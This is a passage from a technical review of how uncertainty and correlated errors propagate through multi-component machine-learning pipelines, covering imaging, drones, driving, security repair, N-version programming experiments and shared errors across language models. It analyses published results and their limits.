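| Multiple sclerosis | marks lesions | marks them again, using the first result | 1,073 patients, a fifth of the data kept for testing |
| Brain tumour | synthesises a missing type of scan | outlines the tumour | 228 patients for training, 66 for testing |
| Alzheimer's disease | outlines the hippocampus | predicts two clinical scores | 135 scans for the first network, 865 for the second |

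They ran the first network 20 times with dropout and passed the mean and variance of its outputs at every voxel (3D pixel) to the second network. In one baseline, the second network received only the original scans; in another, it received the scans and the mean. Passing the mean improved results by 0.5 to 4% over scans alone, and adding the variance improved them by a further 2 to 12%. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a gain from uncertainty of 1 to 5%. They did not test the multiple sclerosis results for statistical significance because each training run took about four days.

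In one tumour case, the first network synthesised a scan with a false bright spot inside a ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity in the brain. The second network received that scan and three real ones. Without an uncertainty map, it marked the spot as swollen tissue, which cannot occur inside a ventricle. When it also received the map, which showed high uncertainty at the spot, it avoided the mistake.

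The variance did not need to be calibrated for this to work, because the second network learned from examples what a given value implied. But those examples had to resemble the ones it would see in use. A network's uncertainty on its own training scans does not reflect its uncertainty on new ones, so a second network trained on the same scans would learn to misinterpret the uncertainty. Mehta and colleagues therefore trained the two multiple sclerosis networks on separate 40% shares of the data. For tumours, they trained the synthesis network in two halves so it could produce uncertainty maps for patients it had not seen.

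Using a better first network improved results about as much as passing on the variance. Replacing dropout with an ensemble of networks improved results by 1 to 5% when only the mean was passed on, and adding the variance improved them by another 1 to 4%. Passing on the individual samples instead of the variance gave similar results. Mehta and colleagues suggest that there may be no gain when two tasks are not directly related. They measured only accuracy and left the effect on the second network's own uncertainty to future work.

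Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (*Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components*, 2022) measured accuracy and calibration in a simulated drone that flies through gates. A perception network compresses each camera image into ten numbers, and a control network turns those numbers into four velocity commands. The track was a circle of eight gates, which they shifted at random by smaller or larger amounts. Each design flew six tracks three times at each level of shift, so every average below comes from 18 flights.

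| Perception samples passed on | Control | Gates passed, smaller shifts | Gates passed, larger shifts | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, from dropout runs | five networks with uncertainty | 19.77 | 9.22 | 0.00700 |
| 32, from one noisy encoding | five networks with uncertainty | 17.67 | 6.00 | 0.00129 |
| 1 | five networks with uncertainty | 17.33 | 4.00 | 0.00136 |
| 32, from one noisy encoding | one network without uncertainty | 8.33 | 5.00 | 0.05709 |
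| 1 | one network with uncertainty | 15.16 | 4.38 | 0.00050 |

The second and third designs differ only in the number of samples passed on. The extra samples helped the drone pass 2% more gates when the shifts were small and 50% more when they were large. The design in the top row, which also captured uncertainty about the perception network itself, passed the most gates at both levels, but Arnez and colleagues describe its advantage as not significant. They do not report how much the flights varied.

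They suspect the gain was small because the drone flew at the average of the predicted velocities. When two gates were in view, the predictions formed two clusters, one for each gate, and their average could steer the drone between the gates. They suggest using the peak of one cluster instead. If they are right, the samples carried useful information through both networks, and the final averaging discarded it.

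*System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results from using confidence scores in a system that warns pilots about vehicles on a runway. A detector finds objects in images from a Boeing aircraft and gives each a confidence score, and a tracker follows the objects over time. The baseline tracker ignores the scores and starts a track when enough frames contain a detection. Of three alternatives, the one that missed the fewest objects compares the mean and variance of recent scores with histograms of past data. It missed 20.4% of objects, against 21.7% for the baseline, but its false positive rate was 7.9%, against 4.8%. The simplest alternative, which uses only the current score, missed 28.6% and had a false positive rate of 3.2%.

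They also measured robustness by brightening and darkening the images and recording the share of brightness levels at which the average error stayed below a chosen limit. For missed objects, the baseline's error stayed below the limit at 93% of levels and the histogram tracker's at 82%. For false positives, the figures were 80% and 17%. They attribute these results to the detector failing on the altered images, after which no tracker could do much to recover.

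These robustness figures are rough. The simplest tracker scored zero for robustness, even though it had the lowest false positive rate on unaltered images, far below the limit of 11%. A brightness level counts toward robustness only if a curve fitted to 11 levels shows with 90% confidence that the error is below the limit, and the curve was presumably too uncertain to show this at any level.

The same team studied a driving system in which a network called Trajectron++ forecasts the paths of other road users, a planner chooses a route and a controller refines it. They used 12,452 data points from nuScenes, a set of real drives in Boston and Singapore. They measured each forecast's uncertainty either by the spread of the most likely path or by how evenly the probability was divided among alternative paths. One planner responded to high uncertainty by keeping further away from the nearest road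 user, and another was meant to respond by keeping to its lane. The table gives average costs, in hundredths, relative to a system given the other road user's actual future movements, so lower is better.

| Uncertainty score | Planner | Overall driving cost | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Spread of likeliest path | keeps away | −0.76 | 0.38 |
| Spread of likeliest path | keeps to lane | −0.49 | 7.77 |
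| Division among paths | keeps away | 2.90 | −2.63 |
| Division among paths | keeps to lane | −0.19 | 8.28 |

Only one of the four designs beat the baseline on both costs, and its safety gain was tiny. With the other uncertainty score, the same planner had the best safety cost and the worst overall cost. The safety cost is the negative of the smallest distance to any other road user. If those distances are in metres, as others in the paper are, the worst design came about 8 cm closer to other road users than the baseline did, and the best stayed about 3 cm further away.

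The lane-keeping planner's formula probably explains part of its poor safety result. For an uncertainty score σ between 0 and 1, the planner multiplies the costs of colliding and of missing the goal by σ, and the costs of leaving the lane by 1/(1 − σ). The weight on lane-keeping relative to avoiding collisions therefore changes by a factor of

1/(σ(1 − σ)),

which is 11 when σ is 0.1, 4 when it is 0.5 and 11 again when it is 0.9. The planner thus gives a nearly certain forecast as little relative weight as a nearly worthless one. Deglurkar and colleagues found that this planner worked best when σ was around 0.5, and they acknowledge that the choice of formula matters greatly. Its results are better evidence about this formula than about the value of passing uncertainty to a planner.

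*Dependable Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles Considering Perception Uncertainties* (Zhang, 2024) uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which has a copy of each variable for every time step, to pass uncertainty about a pedestrian's position to a rule that weighs the possible outcomes of each manoeuvre. Zhang reports better safety in simulations where pedestrians behave unexpectedly and on real driving data from changing weather. A similar difficulty arises here because the method also updates the values that the rule assigns to outcomes, so the improvement cannot be credited to the uncertainty alone.

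### How good the signal needs to be

The other analysis by Deglurkar and colleagues works backwards from a requirement on the whole system to a requirement on one component's uncertainty signal. The system requirement is that the cost *C* should exceed a limit *c* with a probability below α. Let *l* describe how well the signal matches the component's actual errors. In the runway system, *l* is the detector's calibration error over one track. Adding up the cases gives

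Σ P(*C* > *c* | *l*) P(*l*) < α.

The engineer estimates the first factor by running the downstream components on data and counting how often the cost is too high at each value of *l*. The engineer then uses the inequality to determine how often the detector may produce each level of calibration error.

Suppose a tracker fails on 5% of tracks when the detector's scores are well calibrated and on 60% when they are badly calibrated. If the system may fail on at most 10% of tracks, the scores can be badly calibrated on no more than 9%. If a better tracker fails on only 20% of the badly calibrated tracks, that limit rises to 33%. Deglurkar and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 12 landing scenarios, where the two trackers that averaged recent scores tolerated more calibration error than the one that used only the current score. They conclude that measuring a component's calibration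 on its own is not enough, because the acceptable error depends on how later components use its output.

The calculation relies on twelve scenarios, which may not represent every airport or kind of weather, and the analyst has to re-estimate the failure rates whenever the tracker changes. The method also assumes an open-loop system, in which earlier outputs affect later inputs only through a history that the analyst has included. Driving can break this assumption, because a car's manoeuvres can change what other drivers do next. The team leaves such closed-loop cases to future work.

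The same analysis shows why a safety gain in the planner that keeps away from other road users is weak evidence that the uncertainty signal is good. Higher uncertainty scores generally produced safer plans, whether or not the forecast was accurate, because the planner left more room. A predictor that always gave high scores could therefore meet the safety requirement more easily than one whose scores tracked its errors, although overall driving would suffer. The comparison does not include a planner given a constantly high score, which would show how much of the safety gain came from caution alone.

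### Trust in the final uncertainty

In the drone experiment, better navigation came with worse calibration. The design that passed the most gates had a calibration error more than five times that of the runner-up and 14 times that of the single network that received one sample. Arnez and colleagues explain that dropout spread the perception outputs over a wider range than the control networks were trained on. The medical imaging team avoided this kind of mismatch by training the second network on the first network's uncertainty.

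The calibration errors were measured on validation images from the control network's own dataset, while the gate counts come from tracks with shifted gates. The wider uncertainty of the top design might be excessive on familiar images but appropriate on the harder tracks. Nobody measured calibration on those tracks, so the experiment does not show which design's uncertainty a pilot should trust there.

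In *Propagation and Attribution of Uncertainty in Medical Imaging Pipelines*, Feiner, Menten and colleagues (2023) estimate the uncertainty of a pipeline's final output and trace where it comes from. Their first network reconstructs an MR image from incomplete scanner data and gives a mean and variance for each pixel. They sample 256 possible images from these and run the second network on each. When the second network predicts a number, they use the law of total variance to split the variance of the result into a part that comes from reconstruction and a part that the second network outputs as its own uncertainty. They argue that this split isn't possible when uncertainty maps are fed in as extra inputs, because the second network mixes them with its other inputs.

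One test task was to predict brain volume, using 818 scans with a fifth kept for testing. The table gives standard deviations and typical (root-mean-square) errors in millilitres.

| Share of scanner data used | From reconstruction | Second network's own | Combined | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 22.0 | 59.9 | 64.2 | 78.9 |
| 1/4 | 24.6 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 80.9 |
| 1/6 | 25.1 | 62.3 | 67.6 | 81.6 |
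| 1/8 | 24.6 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 83.7 |

Reconstruction accounts for only 12 to 14% of the combined variance at every level, so an engineer who wants a more certain volume should start with the second network. In a separate task, identifying whether an image showed a left or right knee, reconstruction's share of the total entropy rose from 16% with a quarter of the scanner data to 25% with one sixty-fourth, while accuracy on 199 test images fell from 99.2% to 96.7%.

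The brain-volume figures also allow a rough check of whether the pipeline's uncertainty estimates match its errors. With half of the scanner data, the combined standard deviation is 19% smaller than the typical error, so the pipeline is overconfident on average. The second network's own estimate is 24% too small, and adding the uncertainty from reconstruction closes only some of the gap. Even that improvement may not be real, because the second network learned to estimate its own uncertainty while receiving sampled images, and it might have given a larger estimate if trained without them. Feiner and colleagues did not train such a baseline, and they describe calibration as an unresolved challenge.

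Their samples also treat each pixel's error as independent of its neighbours', which they acknowledge as a limitation. If a volume depended on the sum of 10,000 pixels, each with an error of standard deviation 1, independent errors would give the sum a standard deviation of 100. If every pixel were off by the same amount, the sum's standard deviation would be 10,000. Real reconstruction errors probably fall between these two cases, so the 12 to 14% may well be too low. The method also leaves out epistemic uncertainty in both networks.

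### A range for a security pipeline

An analyst can calculate a range for a pipeline's performance even when nobody has tested the whole pipeline. *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues, 2024) does this for software that finds and repairs vulnerable code. A detector flags suspicious code, a fixer tries to repair it, and the detector scans the result. If the detector finds a fraction *r* of the vulnerabilities (its recall) and the fixer repairs a fraction *f* of those it receives, the pipeline repairs a fraction *f* × *r* of all the vulnerabilities. The formula assumes the fixer never damages good code.

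The team collected 2,328 recall values from 115 publications to see how uncertain *r* is. The values ranged from 0.07 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.74. The simulator draws recall values from bounds that cover every distribution with that minimum, maximum and mean. For a fixer that repairs half of what it receives, the pipeline's simulated repair rate is between 3% and 50%.

One of the two case studies applies this to AIBugHunter, a pipeline whose developers had tested its two learned components only separately. The detector's reported recall was 0.86, and the fixer's reported accuracy was 0.44. The simulation gives a repair rate between 3% and 47%, which Mezzi and colleagues compare with the fixer's 44%. A better baseline is 38% (0.86 × 0.44), because the fixer never receives the vulnerabilities that the detector misses. With a perfect detector, the formula would give 44%, so the extra three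 points are presumably random variation in a simulation of 879 code samples.

The bottom of the range assumes that AIBugHunter's detector is as bad as the worst one in the literature. Because the repair rate is proportional to recall, its average depends only on the average published recall, 0.74, and not on the shape of the distribution. That average is 0.74 × 0.44, or 33%. An analyst who knew nothing about the detector might reasonably start from 33% and keep the wide range, while one who trusted the reported recall of 0.86 would use a much narrower range around 38%. Nobody compared the simulation with results from the actual pipeline, so it can't be used to determine which range is right.

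The other case study concerns rule-based repair tools and involves no learned components. People checked the best tool's 22 patches and found that 16 were correct (73%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 87%). The figures here are from the 2024 preprint. The journal version, *Risks of ignoring uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

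The simulator also counts the vulnerabilities that the detector misses over both scans. If the fixer repairs half of the vulnerabilities it receives, this total is about 1.37 times the number missed in the first scan, because the detector can miss some of the failed repairs in the second. Mezzi and colleagues state that the number missed increases with recall, but under their formula only the ratio of total misses to first-scan misses does. Raising recall from 0.74 to 0.90 would increase this ratio from 1.37 to 1.45 but reduce the share of vulnerabilities missed over the two scans from 36% to 15%.

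The ratio also depends on the second scan being independent of the first. If a failed repair leaves the code unchanged, a deterministic detector will flag the flaw again. A failed repair can also change the code just enough to hide the flaw from the detector. The simulator uses the same recall for both scans and draws each result independently, so it represents neither case.

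## When components fail together

Separate components can be wrong for the same reason, just as two scans by one detector can. Two models may have learned the same errors from the same documents, or developers may have adapted both from one base model. Both may work from the same badly worded prompt or receive the same wrong passage from an upstream component. Each of these is a common cause, a shared source of error that makes several components fail together. The components may be three models voting on chemical-hazard statements or successive steps in one agent's run.

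Components that fail from a common cause differ from components that simply depend on the one before. In the running example, the writer does worse when the retriever misses, and its two accuracy rates of 95% and 20% already account for that. But if the writer and the checker share a base model that learned a falsehood, the checker will accept more than 20% of the writer's wrong answers. Testing the checker on other models' wrong answers might not reveal the problem.

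### The covariance term

For two components in series, correlated errors add a third term to the first-order rule:

Var(*Y*) ≈ *g*′(μ)² σ₁² + σ₂² + 2*g*′(μ) ρ σ₁ σ₂,

where ρ is the correlation between the two components' errors. With a slope of 2 and standard deviations of 1, the variance is 5 + 4ρ. A correlation of 0.5 raises it from 5 to 7, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 3, because the second component's error then tends to cancel what it receives from the first. The sign of the slope matters as much as the sign of the correlation. If the second component's output fell by two units for each unit of input, a correlation of 0.5 would lower the variance to 3.

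Positive correlation also limits the benefit of averaging. The average of ten estimates, each with an error variance of 1, has a variance of 0.1 if the errors are independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.55, and adding more estimates cannot bring it below 0.5.

### Copulas and Du's framework

The correlation is all an analyst needs to work out the variance of a sum, but it doesn't determine how often two components both make a large error. For that, the analyst needs their joint distribution. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one with a chosen dependence. It works on percentiles. If *F*₁ and *F*₂ give the percentile of each component's output within its own distribution, Sklar's theorem states that some copula *C* satisfies

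P(*Y*₁ ≤ *y*₁ and *Y*₂ ≤ *y*₂) = *C*(*F*₁(*y*₁), *F*₂(*y*₂)).

The copula of two components' outputs is *C*(*u*, *v*) = *uv* when the outputs are independent and *C*(*u*, *v*) = min(*u*, *v*) when they have the strongest possible positive dependence. If each component fails whenever its output falls in the lowest tenth of its distribution, both fail at once 1% of the time in the first case and 10% of the time in the second.

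Du (2025), in *System-Level Uncertainty Quantification with Multiple Machine Learning Models*, uses a copula to handle several models with dependent errors and random inputs. Models trained on the same data points may err together, and the size of each model's error may vary with the input. Du's method turns all of this into independent standard normal variables in three steps:

1. Replace each model's output with its percentile *Z* in the distribution predicted for that input. The percentile is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the input, which separates a model's luck from the input-dependent size of its errors.
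2. Convert each percentile into a standard normal value *W*. The 84th percentile, for example, becomes 1.
3. Remove the correlation between these values by multiplying them by the inverse of a matrix computed from their correlations.

A standard transformation converts correlated random variables, such as the errors of several models, into independent normal values. To simulate the system, an analyst draws independent normal values and reverses the transformation. For two models with a correlation of 0.5, the independent draws *U*₁ and *U*₂ give the correlated values *W*₁ = *U*₁ and *W*₂ = 0.5*U*₁ + 0.87*U*₂. If *U*₁ = 1 and *U*₂ = 0, the first model's error is at the 84th percentile of its distribution and the second's is at the 69th. The size of the error at each percentile depends on the input.

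The user has to supply the joint distribution of the inputs and the joint distribution of the model errors at every input, including their correlations. A Gaussian process fitted to several outputs together provides the error correlations, but for two networks from different suppliers, someone has to measure them by running both networks on cases where the truth is known. A correlation of 0.5 measured on 100 such cases has a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.63, which puts the variance of the two-component chain between 6.3 and 7.5. If the correlation also differs between easy and hard inputs, 100 cases are too few.

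Du describes the values from step two as jointly normal, but the conversion guarantees only that each is normal on its own. Treating them as jointly normal assumes a Gaussian copula, which can badly understate how often rare failures coincide. Du also suggests computing Sobol indices on the independent variables, but these variables no longer correspond to individual models. The shared part of the models' errors is attributed to the first variable, so the indices depend on the order in which the models are listed. Du presents the framework as theory, without a numerical test, and leaves the algorithms to later work.

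### Majority votes and the beta-factor model

Shared causes of failure do the most damage in systems that rely on redundancy. Suppose three components answer the same question, each fails 10% of the time, and the system takes the majority answer. The vote fails if at least two components fail. If failures are independent, this happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

Reliability engineers often allow for common causes with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that makes all of them fail at once. If each component fails with probability *q*, then

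P(vote fails) ≈ β*q* + 3[(1 − β)*q*]² − 2[(1 − β)*q*]³.

With *q* = 10% and 30% of failures shared, a vote among three components fails 4.4% of the time: 3 percentage points come from the shared cause and 1.4 from coincidence. If all failures are shared, the vote fails 10% of the time and the two extra components don't help. With 30% of failures shared, a vote among five fails 3.3% of the time, and adding more components can't bring that below 3% because it reduces only the coincidental failures.

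Shared failures matter more when the components are more reliable. If each component fails only 1% of the time and 30% of those failures are shared, the vote fails 0.31% of the time instead of 0.03%. This is about eleven times as often, compared with 1.6 times in the example above.

When components tend to fail together, an analyst who assumes they fail independently will overestimate the reliability of a vote but underestimate the reliability of a chain that needs every component to work. For example, three components that each work 90% of the time all work 73% of the time if they fail independently, but 90% of the time if they always fail together.

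The beta-factor model also shows how much the choice of copula matters. The table gives the probability that a second component fails when the first has failed.

| Failure rate of each component | Independent | Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | 30% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 35% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 30% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 2% | 30% |

At a failure rate of 10%, distinguishing the last two models would take a large test. At 0.01%, they differ by a factor of 13, but a test of ordinary size still couldn't distinguish them because it would contain no joint failures.

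### Why separately built versions fail on the same inputs

The beta-factor model takes the shared fraction as given. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why there should be one even when developers work in complete isolation. They studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to one specification and the system takes a majority vote. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all the programs that might be written that would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over inputs gives

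P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent, so programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely and both coins are always tossed under the same one, both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

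The effect is larger when difficulty varies more across inputs. Suppose each of three components fails on 2.5% of easy inputs and 40% of hard ones, and one input in five is hard. Each component still fails 10% of the time overall, but a majority vote fails 7.2% of the time, almost always on hard inputs. Voting increases the failure rate on inputs where more than half of all possible versions fail. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a vote among three fails 65% of the time and a vote among five fails 68% of the time.

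In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a single version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of possible versions to fail. If versions failed independently, five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but their model requires seventeen. They had no data on how θ, the share of versions that fail on a given input, varies in real programs, so seventeen is only an illustration.

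Their model draws every version from the same population of developers. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends it to versions developed by different methods and shows that this diversity lowers the chance of joint failure. In the coin example, if the condition that makes tails more likely on one coin makes it less likely on the other, both land tails only 24% of the time, less often than if the coins were independent. In AI systems, this is a reason to pair a language model with a component that tends to fail on different inputs, such as a calculator or a database lookup, rather than with another language model.

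### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million random inputs alongside a trusted reference version.

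The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. The gap is about 100 standard deviations. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. If these two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

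Some shared faults were mistakes in geometry or numerical analysis. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Others recognised only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line.

Advocates of N-version programming, mainly Avizienis and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually on a small problem with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were published. They add that the students did their own testing before the 200 tests, which were only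 an entry requirement. The critics also reported finding few identical faults in their own six programs. Knight and Leveson reply that different faults can cause failures on the same input, and that the critics never tested their programs' failures for independence.

The last point refutes the claim that the critics' results contradicted the experiment, but it doesn't show that a stricter process would have made no difference, because nobody had compared two processes on the same problem. Better evidence on that question comes from *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study of 20 programs by Eckhardt and colleagues. Knight and Leveson say that its development method closely resembled the critics', that Kelly himself took part, and that its results were also inconsistent with independent failures.

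Another objection is stronger for AI systems. Joseph argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions make the same error, since the voter can detect versions that fail in different ways. Knight and Leveson reply that a system has failed if it produces no output when one is needed. That is right for a missile interceptor or a flight control system, but a question-answering service can often decline to answer. For such a service, it matters whether components that fail together also give the same wrong answer.

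By the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, a vote among three versions failed on 0.004% of inputs, about a seventeenth of the average single version's rate. Independent failures would have made the rate roughly 40 times lower still, but Knight and Leveson did not conclude that redundancy is useless. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring redundancy effectiveness, the share of the improvement expected under independence that voting achieves. For these figures, it is about 94%. That might satisfy someone who wants fewer failures, but anyone who certified the system using the independence formula would underestimate its failure rate by a factor of about 40.

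Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. The arithmetic supports them. The usual target for critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours. Two versions of a program that fail independently would meet it if each failed about once in 32,000 hours, a rate that testing could confirm. But showing that they fail together rarely enough would take about three billion hours of running both without a joint failure.

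### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which produced at most one program. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 tests. On 429 of a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

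Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Two of the launch conditions require the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the agent or the language did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 55% of pairs from different systems. Ron and colleagues attribute many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake belongs with the hard parts, since the requirement was clear.

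They then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and took majority votes. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131, which they present as strong evidence for the practice. But one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the single-program mean would have been 173. Voting neutralised this outlier very well but was much less effective at removing the shared mistake. The worst group of three still failed 419 times, which is also the number of inputs on which programs failed together within each of the three languages.

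### Correlated errors across language models

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, reported that wrong answers were systematically correlated across language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on a larger scale, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They compared this with the rate expected if each model picked among the wrong options at random.

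| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matching wrong answers | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The baselines differ because HELM's questions have three wrong options and most of HuggingFace's have nine. In an extreme case, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

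Models can agree on wrong answers more often than the random baseline predicts because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of the three wrong options on every HELM question attracted three quarters of all errors, two models that shared nothing else would still choose the same wrong option 59% of the time when both were wrong. The excess over the baseline therefore doesn't prove that the models share training data or design. The reason for the excess hardly matters for predicting joint failures, but it matters for preventing them, because switching suppliers would not make a tempting option less tempting.

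Kim and colleagues also used a regression to examine which pairs of models most often give the same wrong answer when both err. On HELM, sharing a developer raises this rate by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy has a much larger effect. Two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would match on about 74% of their joint errors. This may partly reflect the questions that good models still miss, which could be unusually deceptive or have a wrong answer key. With a wrong key, all models that give the correct answer are marked wrong, so their errors match.

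Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA, which counts all questions and adjusts for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 65% (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42.

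This baseline is also too low by Eckhardt and Lee's argument, because it treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose both models are always right on half the questions and right 60% of the time on the rest. Even if their errors are otherwise independent and evenly spread, κ is 0.15.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose strongly with accuracy on two collections of questions. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the trend. They used only multiple-choice questions for this comparison, so the trend may not hold for free-text answers, which most compound systems pass between components.

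Both teams found that similarity between models biases how one judges another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overrated models less accurate than the one supplying the key, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever both models had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge free-text answers without a key. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and a model from another family as 67%, although the first scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the second scored 51%. Judges' scores still correlated with similarity after adjusting for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

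In the running example, suppose the questions have four options, and the checker answers each one itself and accepts the writer's answer if the two match. The checker is wrong on 5% of the questions the writer gets right and on half of those the writer gets wrong, or about 11% overall. If its errors were instead spread evenly over all questions, and wrong answers matched at the random rate of one in three, 0.6% of accepted answers would be wrong. With the original error rates, the figure is 2.4%, and it rises to 4.3% if wrong answers match at the HELM rate of 60%. Failing on the same questions therefore adds about as much error as giving the same wrong answers, but Kim's measure covers only the second effect.

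More recent models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. If each model were right 70% of the time and they failed independently, the majority would be right 95% of the time. The best single model was right on 90.5% of questions. The paper attributes the majority's shortfall against that model to correlated errors, but weak voters can also make a majority less accurate than its best member. An operator would need test data to know in advance which member is best.

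At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the group collectively "knows" the answers. But if 15 models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. To exploit the models' differences, a system would need a way to tell which one is right on each question. Agreement among the models is only weak evidence that an answer is right when they tend to make the same mistakes.

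## Why calibrated components do not make a calibrated system

Even an engineer who knows every component's success rate exactly can rarely tell how often a chain of them succeeds. Suppose a task needs two steps, and each succeeds on 90% of questions. If they fail on the same questions, both succeed on 90%. If they never fail on the same question, both succeed on only 80%. The familiar product, 81%, is right only when the failures are independent. For any number of steps with success rates *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the limits are

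max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) ≤ P(every step succeeds) ≤ min *p*ᵢ.

| Steps | Success rate of each | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |

Calibration does not narrow these limits. Ten perfectly calibrated components that each report 90% confidence could still form a system that always fails, if each failed on a different tenth of the questions. The range is useful only when the failure rates add up to much less than one.

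### Inputs from an imperfect component

A component's success rate can also change when it joins a system. In the running example, the writer is right 95% of the time when it gets the right passage, but only 87.5% of the time on the passages the retriever gives it. *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why calibration on clean inputs fails in a system of two modules. Upstream errors give the downstream module inputs unlike those in its calibration data. They also mean that the right output for the module can be the wrong output for the system. For example, a writer that receives last year's price list may report last year's price faithfully, which is correct for the passage but wrong for the user.

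Reweighting the calibration cases to resemble the new inputs can correct for the change, but it can't help if the writer was scored in the calibration data against the passage instead of the user's question.

### Calibrated steps and calibrated runs

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, defines two kinds of calibration for language-model agents. An agent has step-level calibration if its confidence in individual steps is calibrated. It has trajectory-level calibration if its forecasts after each step of whether the whole run will succeed are calibrated. These forecasts must be calibrated at each step number separately, so that underconfidence early in a run cannot offset overconfidence later.

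Calibrated confidence in each step does not imply that the product of the step confidences is calibrated. In one counterexample, a single fair coin flip decides whether each of two steps succeeds. The agent always gives each step 50% confidence, which is correct, so the product is 25%. But the run succeeds 50% of the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

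The heads-and-tails counterexample depends on judging each step by its own local goal. If a step counted as successful only when the whole run could still succeed, the 50% confidences would no longer be calibrated, and the counterexample would no longer hold. But nobody can observe that kind of success while the agent is working, so it would have to be estimated, which is the original problem.

Some success rates do multiply exactly, whatever the dependence. Let *q*ₖ be the success rate of step *k* among runs in which every earlier step succeeded. The probability that all steps succeed is the product of the *q*ₖ. The ordinary success rate *p*ₖ includes runs that have already gone wrong, and Lin and colleagues bound the error from multiplying these ordinary rates instead:

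|*R* − *p*₁*p*₂…*p*_T| ≤ Σ |*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ|,

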